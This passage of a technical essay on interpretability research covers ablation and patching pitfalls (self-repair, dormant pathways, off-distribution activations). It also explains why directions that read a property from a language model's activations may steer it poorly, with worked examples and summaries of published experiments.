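6. Compute the output from these mixed activations and compare it with the correct label for the first string. Repeat for many strings and average the loss (the measure of error).

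The result is the share of the network's performance that survives:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the network's normal loss, and L_random is its loss when the labels are shuffled among the outputs. If these are 0.2 and 1.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, the explanation recovers 0.8 of the 1.0 difference between them, or 80%.

This solves only part of the problem. Each inserted value comes from a real string, but P, Q and R now hold values from three different strings, and a real string might not produce that combination. The researchers want the mixed inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable" but admit they don't know which correlations must be preserved. By default, they draw a single string for all the irrelevant activations that feed the same part, so that at least these are consistent with one another.

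A good score also reflects only average performance. Suppose a network stores two quantities in one neuron, and they sometimes interfere and cause errors. An explanation that treats the interference as random noise can still recover the full loss, because scrubbing moves the errors to other inputs without changing how many there are. But that explanation can't predict which inputs the network will get wrong.

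### Parts that compensate

Even a realistic replacement can mislead if the rest of the network adjusts to it. Each transformer layer has attention heads and an *MLP*, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the *residual stream*, from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. A part's direct effect is the amount its output adds to a given token's score. Removing the part should lower the score by at least this much, and by more if later parts use its output.

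McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer usually lowers the score of the model's leading token by less than the layer directly contributed to it. They used a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on 15 other prompts, editing one layer at a time. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later parts restored about 70% of the lost score. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after the edit. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as an explanation for such backup behaviour in GPT-2 small, but the Chinchilla-family model was trained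 without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of a model called Pythia-1B. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then

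change in score − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that when an attention head is removed, later layers can make up for part of the loss. This self-repair occurred for many heads in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and on some tokens the model did better without the head than with it.

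Some of this repair involves no backup. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by its overall size, S. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies what is left. If S′ is the size after ablation, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution even though no other part of the network has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The rescaling also depends on the method of ablation. On the tokens where one head had its largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation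 and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the score of the right token even when the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the scale fixed.

Other repair comes from parts that were already cancelling the head's output. If a head adds x to a score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7x, the head's net contribution is 0.3x. If the head is removed, the MLP has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found such cancelling in runs with no ablation. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would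 mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Some of what looks like a response to damage is therefore probably normal operation. But GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern between layers, so the pattern can't explain every case.

Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair does only limited harm to circuit discovery, because it is usually incomplete and a few parts matter far more than the rest. A researcher will still find those parts, but may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones.

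### Waking a dormant pathway

Compensation hides effects that exist in the normal network. An edit can also create an effect that doesn't exist there, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit does the copying. The first carries x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always 0, so the researchers call it *dormant*.

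A run with x = 1 has the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and a run with x = 5 has (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. A researcher could instead patch the direction that weights the first two units equally. Those units sum to 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also gives the expected output, but by a route that the network never uses, because the difference between the runs comes from the disconnected first unit while the output changes through the dormant second unit.

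Real transformers have many dimensions that make this possible. In GPT-2 small, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of an MLP's activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used the indirect-object task to search for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. They looked in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after it. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name and the share of patches that changed the answer as intended. A reduction above 100% means that the patch reversed the preference.

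| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that reaches the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP had no useful effect, but patching a single direction inside it nearly halved the preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the team removed the disconnected part of the direction. The team also found a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, partly because it was consistent with other experiments on the circuit.

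Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as facts about how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They argue that even the third unit of the copying network would fail the test of removing this part. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

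This counterexample works only if the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make it worse. Along the rescaled direction (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. But the supposedly illusory direction has the same output-relevant part, so it passes the rescaled test too. The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in this network, and the example doesn't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions.

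The reply has better arguments against the experiments on real models. In one, the edit changed only 4.2% of answers on a task GPT-2 gets right about 92% of the time, which Wu and colleagues see as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of the model share this job, so one part can matter even if editing it alone rarely changes the answer. A second experiment, on recalling facts, trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues rightly ask for training on many pairs and testing on others.

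The contrast within the MLP holds despite these objections. Patching a single direction moved the output by 46.7%, while patching the entire activation didn't move it that way at all. Changing the output by patching a direction therefore isn't enough to show that the normal network uses that direction. It was still unclear in 2024 how often this misleads researchers in practice.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

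The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to find the layers that recall a fact, then changed the weights there to replace it. But according to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where the fact is apparently not stored. Researchers therefore could not work out where to edit a fact from where they had found it.

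These edits are *rank-one*, meaning they add the outer product of two vectors to a weight matrix, so W becomes W + abᵀ. For an activation h, this changes the layer's output by (b·h)a. Patching along a direction v changes h by some multiple c of v, which changes the output by cWv. If a = Wv and b is chosen so that b·h = c, the edit and the patch have the same effect on that input. So if a patch can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, an edit can too, even in a layer that didn't store the fact. This doesn't show that most successful edits work this way.

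Mueller and colleagues treat explaining a behaviour and editing it as different goals. A researcher who wants to edit should judge the edit by how well the network does the task, what side effects appear and whether the edit works on new inputs. Faithfulness to the original mechanism isn't a separate test for an edit, because any edit that changes the behaviour passes it trivially.

### Distance from natural activations

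In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues measured how far common interventions move activations from natural ones. They tested three methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. With all three, the resulting activations differed from the natural ones by more than their natural baseline.

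Even values copied from real activations can combine into an activation that never occurs naturally. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem. So resampling one unit at a time is safe only if the units' natural values can occur in any combination.

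Leaving the natural range is harmless for many claims if later layers ignore the difference. It does harm when it activates something that is silent on real inputs. In a constructed example, activations of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A later unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is 0 in all four cases. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit rises to 0.5. The network now answers A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that never fires for a natural A. Other edits change nothing in the tested context and then cause a different answer in another, so one set of prompts can't show that an edit is safe.

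The team also tried penalizing edited activations that lie far from natural ones with the same variable values. When they added a small penalty to distributed alignment search on a seven-billion-parameter model, it reduced the distance without lowering interchange accuracy. On a small artificial task, they trained one search only on the network's answers and another only on a version of the penalty. The second search reached an equally high interchange accuracy with a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the first. Alignments with smaller distances also transferred better to new classes. The team cautions that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

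A follow-up, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), supports their view. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to seven billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and a researcher can switch them off to find out whether a given patch depends on them. Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million interventions on tasks where the model had to continue a sentence with the right verb form ("The keys near the cabinet" takes "are") or the right pronoun ("The king from Paris said that" takes "he").

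Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign that a patch had succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, these patches lay closer to natural activations than other successful patches did. Two standard distance measures identified them with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46 on that task, where 0.5 is chance, and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can change the answer with a small shift in activations, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one.

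One proposed method forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, the method's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also compares combinations did better in all of these cases, but on the pronoun task in one model it was no better than chance (0.48).

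Optimised searches readily found the planted routes. On the pronoun task, when the routes pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended on them. On verb forms, where the natural signal is stronger, at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 depended on the routes, though the share was higher in the larger models. A penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut the share in GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

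These shares don't show how often hidden pathways mislead researchers, because Liu and Chen designed theirs to have strong effects. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range, with one exception. When a search in Qwen2.5-7B excluded the best-known direction, about 30% of successes on verb forms relied on such neurons. The low rate elsewhere is reassuring for ordinary patching on simple tasks. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, so natural pathways of that sort could be common and unnoticed.

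The results also affect safeguards already in use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models used in training, flags a patch as suspect if its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations is too large. In the planted models, this measure's performance ranged from worse than chance to fairly good. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) argues that its edits to Google's Gemma 3 kept activations within natural variation, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. Liu and Chen's results make closeness alone weak evidence. The Gemma study's better argument is that edits of similar size at other token positions didn't have the same effect. This makes general disruption unlikely, though a hidden pathway at that one position remains possible.

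### True to the model or true to the data

A parallel dispute concerns *feature attribution*, which divides a model's output on one case among the input variables. (The "features" here are inputs, not directions in the activations.) A common method reveals the variables one at a time, records how the expected output changes, and averages these changes over every possible order. The researcher has to choose how to fill in the variables not yet revealed. Their values can be drawn from the whole dataset regardless of the revealed values, which breaks the correlations between inputs, or only from cases that match the revealed values, which keeps the correlations. Researchers describe the first option as true to the model and the second as true to the data.

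Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant +1 for high income and −1 for low income, and ignores education. High and low values are equally common, and income and education match in 80% of cases. For an applicant who is high on both, treating income and education as independent gives income a credit of 1 and education 0. If the correlation is kept, learning only that education is high raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Education therefore gets 0.6 when it is revealed before income and 0 when it is revealed after, for an average credit of 0.3. Income gets the other 0.7.

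The first answer correctly describes what the model computes, so an applicant should not expect a degree to raise their score if their income stays the same. The second correctly describes what education indicates about the score on real data, which helps someone who has to guess the score without knowing the income. This is again the difference between p(y | do(h)) and p(y | h), with an input variable in place of an internal state.

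Breaking the correlation has the same weakness as an unnatural edit. Suppose income and education always match, and the model contains an odd rule that adds 10 points for high income with low education. No real applicant triggers this rule, but the method tests that combination, so it now gives the same applicant's income a credit of 3.5 and education −2.5. These numbers accurately describe the model, including the odd rule, but they would badly mislead anyone who wants to understand the scores of real applicants.

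### Causes that always occur together

The odd rule is also a reason to make unnatural edits. A researcher who uses only natural data could never discover it, yet it would matter as soon as an applicant with high income and little education appeared. More generally, if two possible causes always change together, a researcher can't learn from observation alone which one produces the output, however much data they collect.

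In the three-unit network, A and C never disagree on normal data, so patching had to make them disagree to show that A outweighs C. The result held on shifted data, where they do disagree. Grant and colleagues describe a related case with two internal variables that rise and fall together, where the second affects the output only through its sign. Swapping the second variable between two inputs creates a pair of values that no real input produces. If the sign is the same, the output doesn't change, and the researcher learns something true about what that variable does from an experiment that a rule against all unnatural states would forbid.

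This defence assumes that later layers respond to the artificial combination as they would to a real input with the same combination. Self-repair and dormant pathways can both break that assumption. A researcher can sometimes check it by writing an input that separates the two causes, such as the sentence about a male nurse in the translation example, and comparing the unedited model's answer with the answer predicted from the edit. When nobody can construct such an input, the edit may be the only evidence of which cause matters, and a researcher should at least check the later layers for activity that never occurs in ordinary runs.

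## Why a direction that reads a property well may steer it badly

Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and sums the results, so its weights form one such direction. Adding this direction raises the probe's score, but it may not change the network's output as intended. The direction that best predicts a property can differ from the direction in which activations move when the property changes, and later layers may respond to a third direction.

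### Weights that cancel noise

Neuroscientists met this problem first. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) contrasts a surgeon, who has to know where a mental function originates before removing brain tissue, with a brain–computer interface for paralysed patients, which only has to extract the right signal. A classifier trained on brain recordings suits the interface, but its weights could mislead the surgeon, because a sensor that picks up nothing relevant can still get a large weight if it helps cancel noise in other sensors.

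An invented example with two numbers shows how. Suppose the activation is (x₁, x₂), and half of all texts have a certain property. The average activation is μ₁ = (1, 0) for texts with the property and μ₀ = (−1, 0) for texts without it, so the difference of means is (2, 0). Within each group, x₁ and x₂ both have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4:

Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

If this variation follows a normal distribution, the best linear classifier has the weights

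w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) = (1/9) [[5, −4], [−4, 5]] (2, 0) = (10/9, −8/9)

The classifier's weights are proportional to (5, −4). x₂ gets a large negative weight, even though its average is the same in both groups, because it can be used to estimate the noise in x₁. Take the activation (3, 4). On its own, x₁ = 3 suggests that the text has the property. But when x₂ is 4, the noise in x₁ is 3.2 on average, and subtracting it leaves −0.2. The classifier's score is 5 × 3 − 4 × 4 = −1, so it correctly leans towards "no".

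Subtracting 0.8x₂ from x₁ reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 2.24 to 1.34 and leaves the group averages 2 apart. The classifier is therefore right about 77% of the time, compared with 67% for one that uses the direction (1, 0).

Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix reverses the correction. Here Σ(5, −4) = (9, 0), which is again the direction of the difference of means. Neuroscientists still use this step. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) applies it to magnetic recordings of the brain because decoders often put weight on locations with no relevant signal.

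In practice, many probes lie between the two directions because training usually penalises large weights. For a probe fitted by least squares in this example, a penalty of strength λ changes the weights to a multiple of (5 + λ, −4). With λ = 35, the weights are a multiple of (40, −4), which has almost the same direction as the difference of means.

The difference of means has its own weakness, because it contains everything that differs between the two groups of texts. If the angry texts in a steering experiment are also shorter than the calm ones, the vector includes length as well as anger.

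### What the later layers read

Suppose the rest of the network responds to r·x, a weighted sum of the two numbers in the activation x. Adding a step v to the activation then changes r·x by r·v. The table shows this change for a step of length 1 along the difference of means, (1, 0), and for one along the probe's weights, about (0.78, −0.62).

| What the later layers read | Step along difference of means | Step along probe's weights |
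|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.78 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0.16 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1 | −0.47 |
| x₁ − 0.8x₂ | 1 | 1.28 |

If the later layers read x₁ + 2x₂, steering along the more accurate probe's direction moves the output the wrong way. If they instead read x₁ − 0.8x₂, they cancel the noise as the probe does, and the probe's direction is the better one for steering. The second case could realistically occur, because cancelling noise helps a network that has learned to use the property just as it helps the probe.

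For a step of fixed length, the best direction is r. Neither the probe nor the difference of means reveals r, because researchers calculate them from activations and labels without looking at the later layers. Finding r requires the network's weights, its gradients or an intervention.

Comparing steps of equal length may also be misleading, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. In this example, ordinary activations have a standard deviation of about 2.24 along the difference of means and only 1.05 along the probe's weights. A step of length 2 is thus 0.9 standard deviations along the difference of means and 1.9 along the probe's weights, so a step along the probe's weights leaves the usual range sooner. If the researcher instead limits the step's Mahalanobis length, which measures distance relative to the natural spread of the data, the step with the largest effect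 is proportional to Σr. If the later layers read the property as well as a linear reader can, r equals w, and Σw is the difference of means. So even in that case, the difference of means gives the largest effect for a given departure from natural activations.

Steering along the probe's direction can also have side effects, because raising x₁ by 2 this way also lowers x₂ by 1.6. If another part of the network uses x₂ to represent, say, how formal the text is, steering will change the formality too.

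Later layers may also not use the readable part at all, as with unit B in the three-unit network. If they do use it, an effective edit may still have to change several layers, even when one layer is enough for reading, because several layers in a transformer may read and rewrite the same information (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*).

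### The causal inner product

At a language model's last layer, r is known because the model scores each word in its vocabulary by multiplying that word's vector with the final activation. Park, Choe and Veitch used this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) to relate reading directions to steering directions.

Suppose four words have these invented vectors:

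| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (−2, −1) | queen (0, −1) |
| French | roi (0, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The female word's vector minus the male word's vector is (2, 0) in both languages. The dot product of the activation with (2, 0) is therefore the log-odds of "queen" over "king", so (1, 0) is the reading direction for gender. The French word's vector minus the English word's vector is (2, 2) for both genders.

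The direction (1, 0) reads gender perfectly, but adding it to the activation raises both the log-odds of female over male and the log-odds of French over English by 2. A researcher who wants to change only the gender should instead add (1, −1), which raises the gender log-odds by 2 and leaves the language log-odds unchanged.

Park and his co-authors call concepts such as gender and language *causally separable*, because each can change without the other. They define a *causal inner product* as a way of measuring angles in which the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. Their proposal is

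⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. For the four words, C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and C⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 0, as it should be. Multiplying the reading direction by C⁻¹ gives (1, −1), the steering direction. In coordinates that make this inner product the ordinary one, the two directions coincide.

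The formula resembles the neuroscientists' correction but uses a different covariance. Haufe and colleagues start from how activations vary and recover the direction in which activations change with a property. The causal inner product starts from the vectors that read the activation and finds a step that changes one output property without changing others. Its choice of C assumes that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary. The method also requires knowing which components read the activation, and in earlier layers these are all the attention heads and neurons that follow.

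### When the size of the step changes its meaning

All of this assumes that the later layers are linear, so that doubling a step doubles its effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this assumption can fail badly in common language models. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards any of four tasks, such as negative sentiment, depending only on which of four strengths he applies. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

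Simple units can produce this behaviour. Let s be the distance moved along a direction, and let two outputs be

A = max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) and B = max(0, s − 1)

At s = 1, A is 1 and B is 0, and these values swap at s = 2. No single reading vector r describes both steps.

Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that an ordinary steering vector changes its meaning with strength. He anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural, but sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural. He also thinks vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences of means while preserving text quality. That fits the linear analysis in one respect, because gradients pass through the later layers and so, unlike a difference of means, carry information about what those layers read.

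### Probes for reading and probes for control

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted to show users what LLaMa2Chat-13B had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and to let users change those inferences. They trained two sets of linear probes on synthetic conversations.

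The *reading probes* used the activation at the last token of an appended chatbot message beginning "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on). The *control probes* used the activation at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer the user. The rest of the training was the same.

To test steering, they wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For gender, they generated one answer while steering the model towards "female" and another while steering it towards "male". They counted the steering as successful if GPT-4 could identify which answer was which.

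| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

The control probes steered better on every attribute, even though the reading probes were 2 to 3 points more accurate on each. Across 120 questions, the control probes succeeded 117 times and the reading probes 105 times. The gap on any single attribute was only one to four questions. The comparison may also favour the control probes somewhat, because Chen and colleagues chose the layers and the strength on a few other questions and then moved the activations the same distance along the reading probes' weights.

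Both directions are classifier weights, so noise cancelling alone can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because their training activations came from the many tasks users requested, rather than from the single task of naming an attribute. In terms of the example, the control probes come from a place in the text where later layers use the user's attributes to answer.

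Successful steering changed the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

Marks and Tegmark compared classifier weights with differences of means in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using activations from true and false statements. Both kinds of direction separated true from false well, but when the researchers added them to the activations, the difference of means was more effective at making the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. We would expect this from the two-number example if later layers don't cancel noise exactly as the probe does. The general truth direction of Ying and colleagues is a related case, since it classified statements in every domain they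 trained on but steered slightly the wrong way.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

A neuron in one of a transformer's MLP layers has separate directions for reading and steering. Its input weights determine how strongly it fires, and its activation scales a fixed output vector that is added to the residual stream. Researchers observe the activation when they use the neuron as a detector and add the output vector when they use it for steering. Training sets the two kinds of weights separately, so a good description of when a neuron fires need not describe its effect.

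Huang, Geiger and colleagues drew this distinction in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *observational mode*, a description such as "fires on years" counts as correct if the neuron fires on all texts that mention years and on no others. In *intervention mode*, it counts as correct if the neuron carries information about years that the model uses, so that swapping the neuron's activation between two texts changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores contained many errors about when the neurons fire, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

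A description of when a neuron fires can miss its effect entirely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the model's output in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect is simple, but the inputs that activate it seem unrelated, and its automated description doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

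A direction can also steer badly if its sign is wrong. The John neuron contributes only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Steering with the stored vector would push the model away from "John".

Sparse autoencoder features also have two parts, an encoder that determines when the feature is active and a decoder direction that researchers add to the model's activations to steer it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish *input features*, which capture patterns in the text, from *output features*, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. They found that few features scored highly in both roles. Dropping those with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, bringing sparse autoencoders close to the performance of supervised methods.

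Choosing the right feature by its description can still be hard. In May 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to promote the word "blue", but a closer look showed that one of them was active on and fed into things not specific to blue.

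### Benchmarks for both jobs

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, call the mismatch a "predict/control discrepancy", a term from earlier work by Wattenberg and Viégas. To measure control, they put several interpretability methods into a common form. Each method turns an activation x into readable features z = σ(xD), where D is a dictionary of directions and σ is often the identity. The researcher changes one feature and converts the result back into an activation.

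The *intervention success rate* measures how often raising a feature makes the corresponding concept appear in the text. Raising a feature that supposedly stands for Paris, for example, should make the model mention Paris more. A second measure tracks how much coherence the text loses, since a model that repeats "Paris" endlessly would have a perfect success rate but be useless. The tests covered four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, with 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics such as coffee, chess and San Francisco.

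The *logit lens*, which treats an intermediate activation as the final one and multiplies it by the model's word vectors, generally had the highest success rate. Sparse autoencoders and probes did worse. Bhalla and colleagues blame spurious correlations that the probes learned and wrong labels on the autoencoders' features.

The causal inner product suggests another reason. To turn a changed word score back into an activation, Bhalla and colleagues use a pseudoinverse of the matrix of word vectors. If the word vectors average zero and the matrix has full rank, the pseudoinverse multiplies each word's vector by C⁻¹, up to scale, which is the same correction that turned (1, 0) into (1, −1) in the four-word example. The logit lens therefore starts from what the last layer reads and adjusts for the other words, while a probe uses neither. The experiments used a low-rank approximation and intermediate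 layers, so the match is only approximate. The ten topics also suit the logit lens, because each is a word or short phrase and the lens has one feature per token.

None of the methods did well in practice. The edits often damaged the text, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods separately for detecting a concept and for steering towards it, using the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning (further training of the model). Differences of means were among the best detectors, and linear probes detected concepts about as well but were clearly worse at steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either.

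The ranking is somewhat surprising, because noise cancelling should make probes better at detection, as it did in the example (77% against 67%). That advantage depends on a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get for thousands of dimensions from a modest number of texts. When the estimate is poor or the penalty on weights is strong, a probe can lose its advantage at detection and still give a worse direction for steering.

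### Multimodal models where reading and control part

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared readability with control in models trained on both text and images. They used the difference between the average text activation and the average image activation as a direction. Then they removed each activation's component along that direction while the models worked on text-only problems.

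In *navigate* problems, the model must decide whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. As a control, the team used problems about the truth of logical expressions. If the direction carries spatial information that the model uses, removing the direction should reduce performance more on navigation than on logic. The team also trained a probe to see whether it could distinguish navigation prompts from logic prompts using only the activation's position along the direction.

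| Model and place | Probe accuracy | Extra loss on the spatial task when the direction is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | 100% | 33.2 points |
| BAGEL, image-understanding direction | 73% | −7.3 points (not distinguishable from 0) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | 54% | 30.0 points (layers 0–8, other tasks) |

In Chameleon-7B, the direction used to read the property can also be used to control the model's behavior. Removing this direction lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6 points. Removing any of 101 random directions had a smaller effect.

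BAGEL has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, both connected to the same language model. The property could be read from the understanding pathway's direction, but removing that direction had no selective effect. Removing up to 32 related directions damaged the model, but hurt control problems at least as much as spatial ones. Removing the generation pathway's direction did have a selective effect, lowering navigation performance by an extra 16.8 points.

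Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. In the understanding pathway, the spatial direction nearly coincides with the direction along which activations vary most (the cosine is above 0.85 at every relevant layer), and the model appears to use that variation for many things. In the generation pathway, the cosine is only about 0.42. Removing the generation direction still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points, so that direction is not purely spatial either.

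The mismatch is clearest in Qwen3-VL-8B. Random directions separated the two types of prompt with an average accuracy of 82.5%, while the direction with a strong causal effect had an accuracy of only 54.0%. A researcher who chose directions by their accuracy would have missed the one with the strong causal effect.

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look in the table. The prompts differ so much in vocabulary ("left" and "forward" against "True" and "and") that a probe on the full activation scores perfectly at every layer of Chameleon-7B. Compared with random directions, Chameleon's perfect score stands out less than BAGEL's 73%, which is 2.65 standard deviations above the random average. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was tested on navigation, but removing the direction hardly affects navigation. The 30-point effect is on questions about coloured objects, with puzzles about liars as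 the control.

Some of Chameleon-7B's drop on navigation questions, from 42% to about 14% after the edit, may reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't accept. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, which is more than the model scored even before the edit, so guessing alone can't explain the drop. Scores on broad knowledge tests barely changed, which makes a general formatting failure less likely but doesn't rule out one specific to this task.

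Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on navigation prompts alone to predict whether the route ends ahead of or behind its start. Across ten models, probes on the full activation were right 83% to 90% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. The directions whose removal disrupts navigation mostly predicted this poorly. So the activations contain information about the endpoint, but a researcher would usually not find it by reading those directions.

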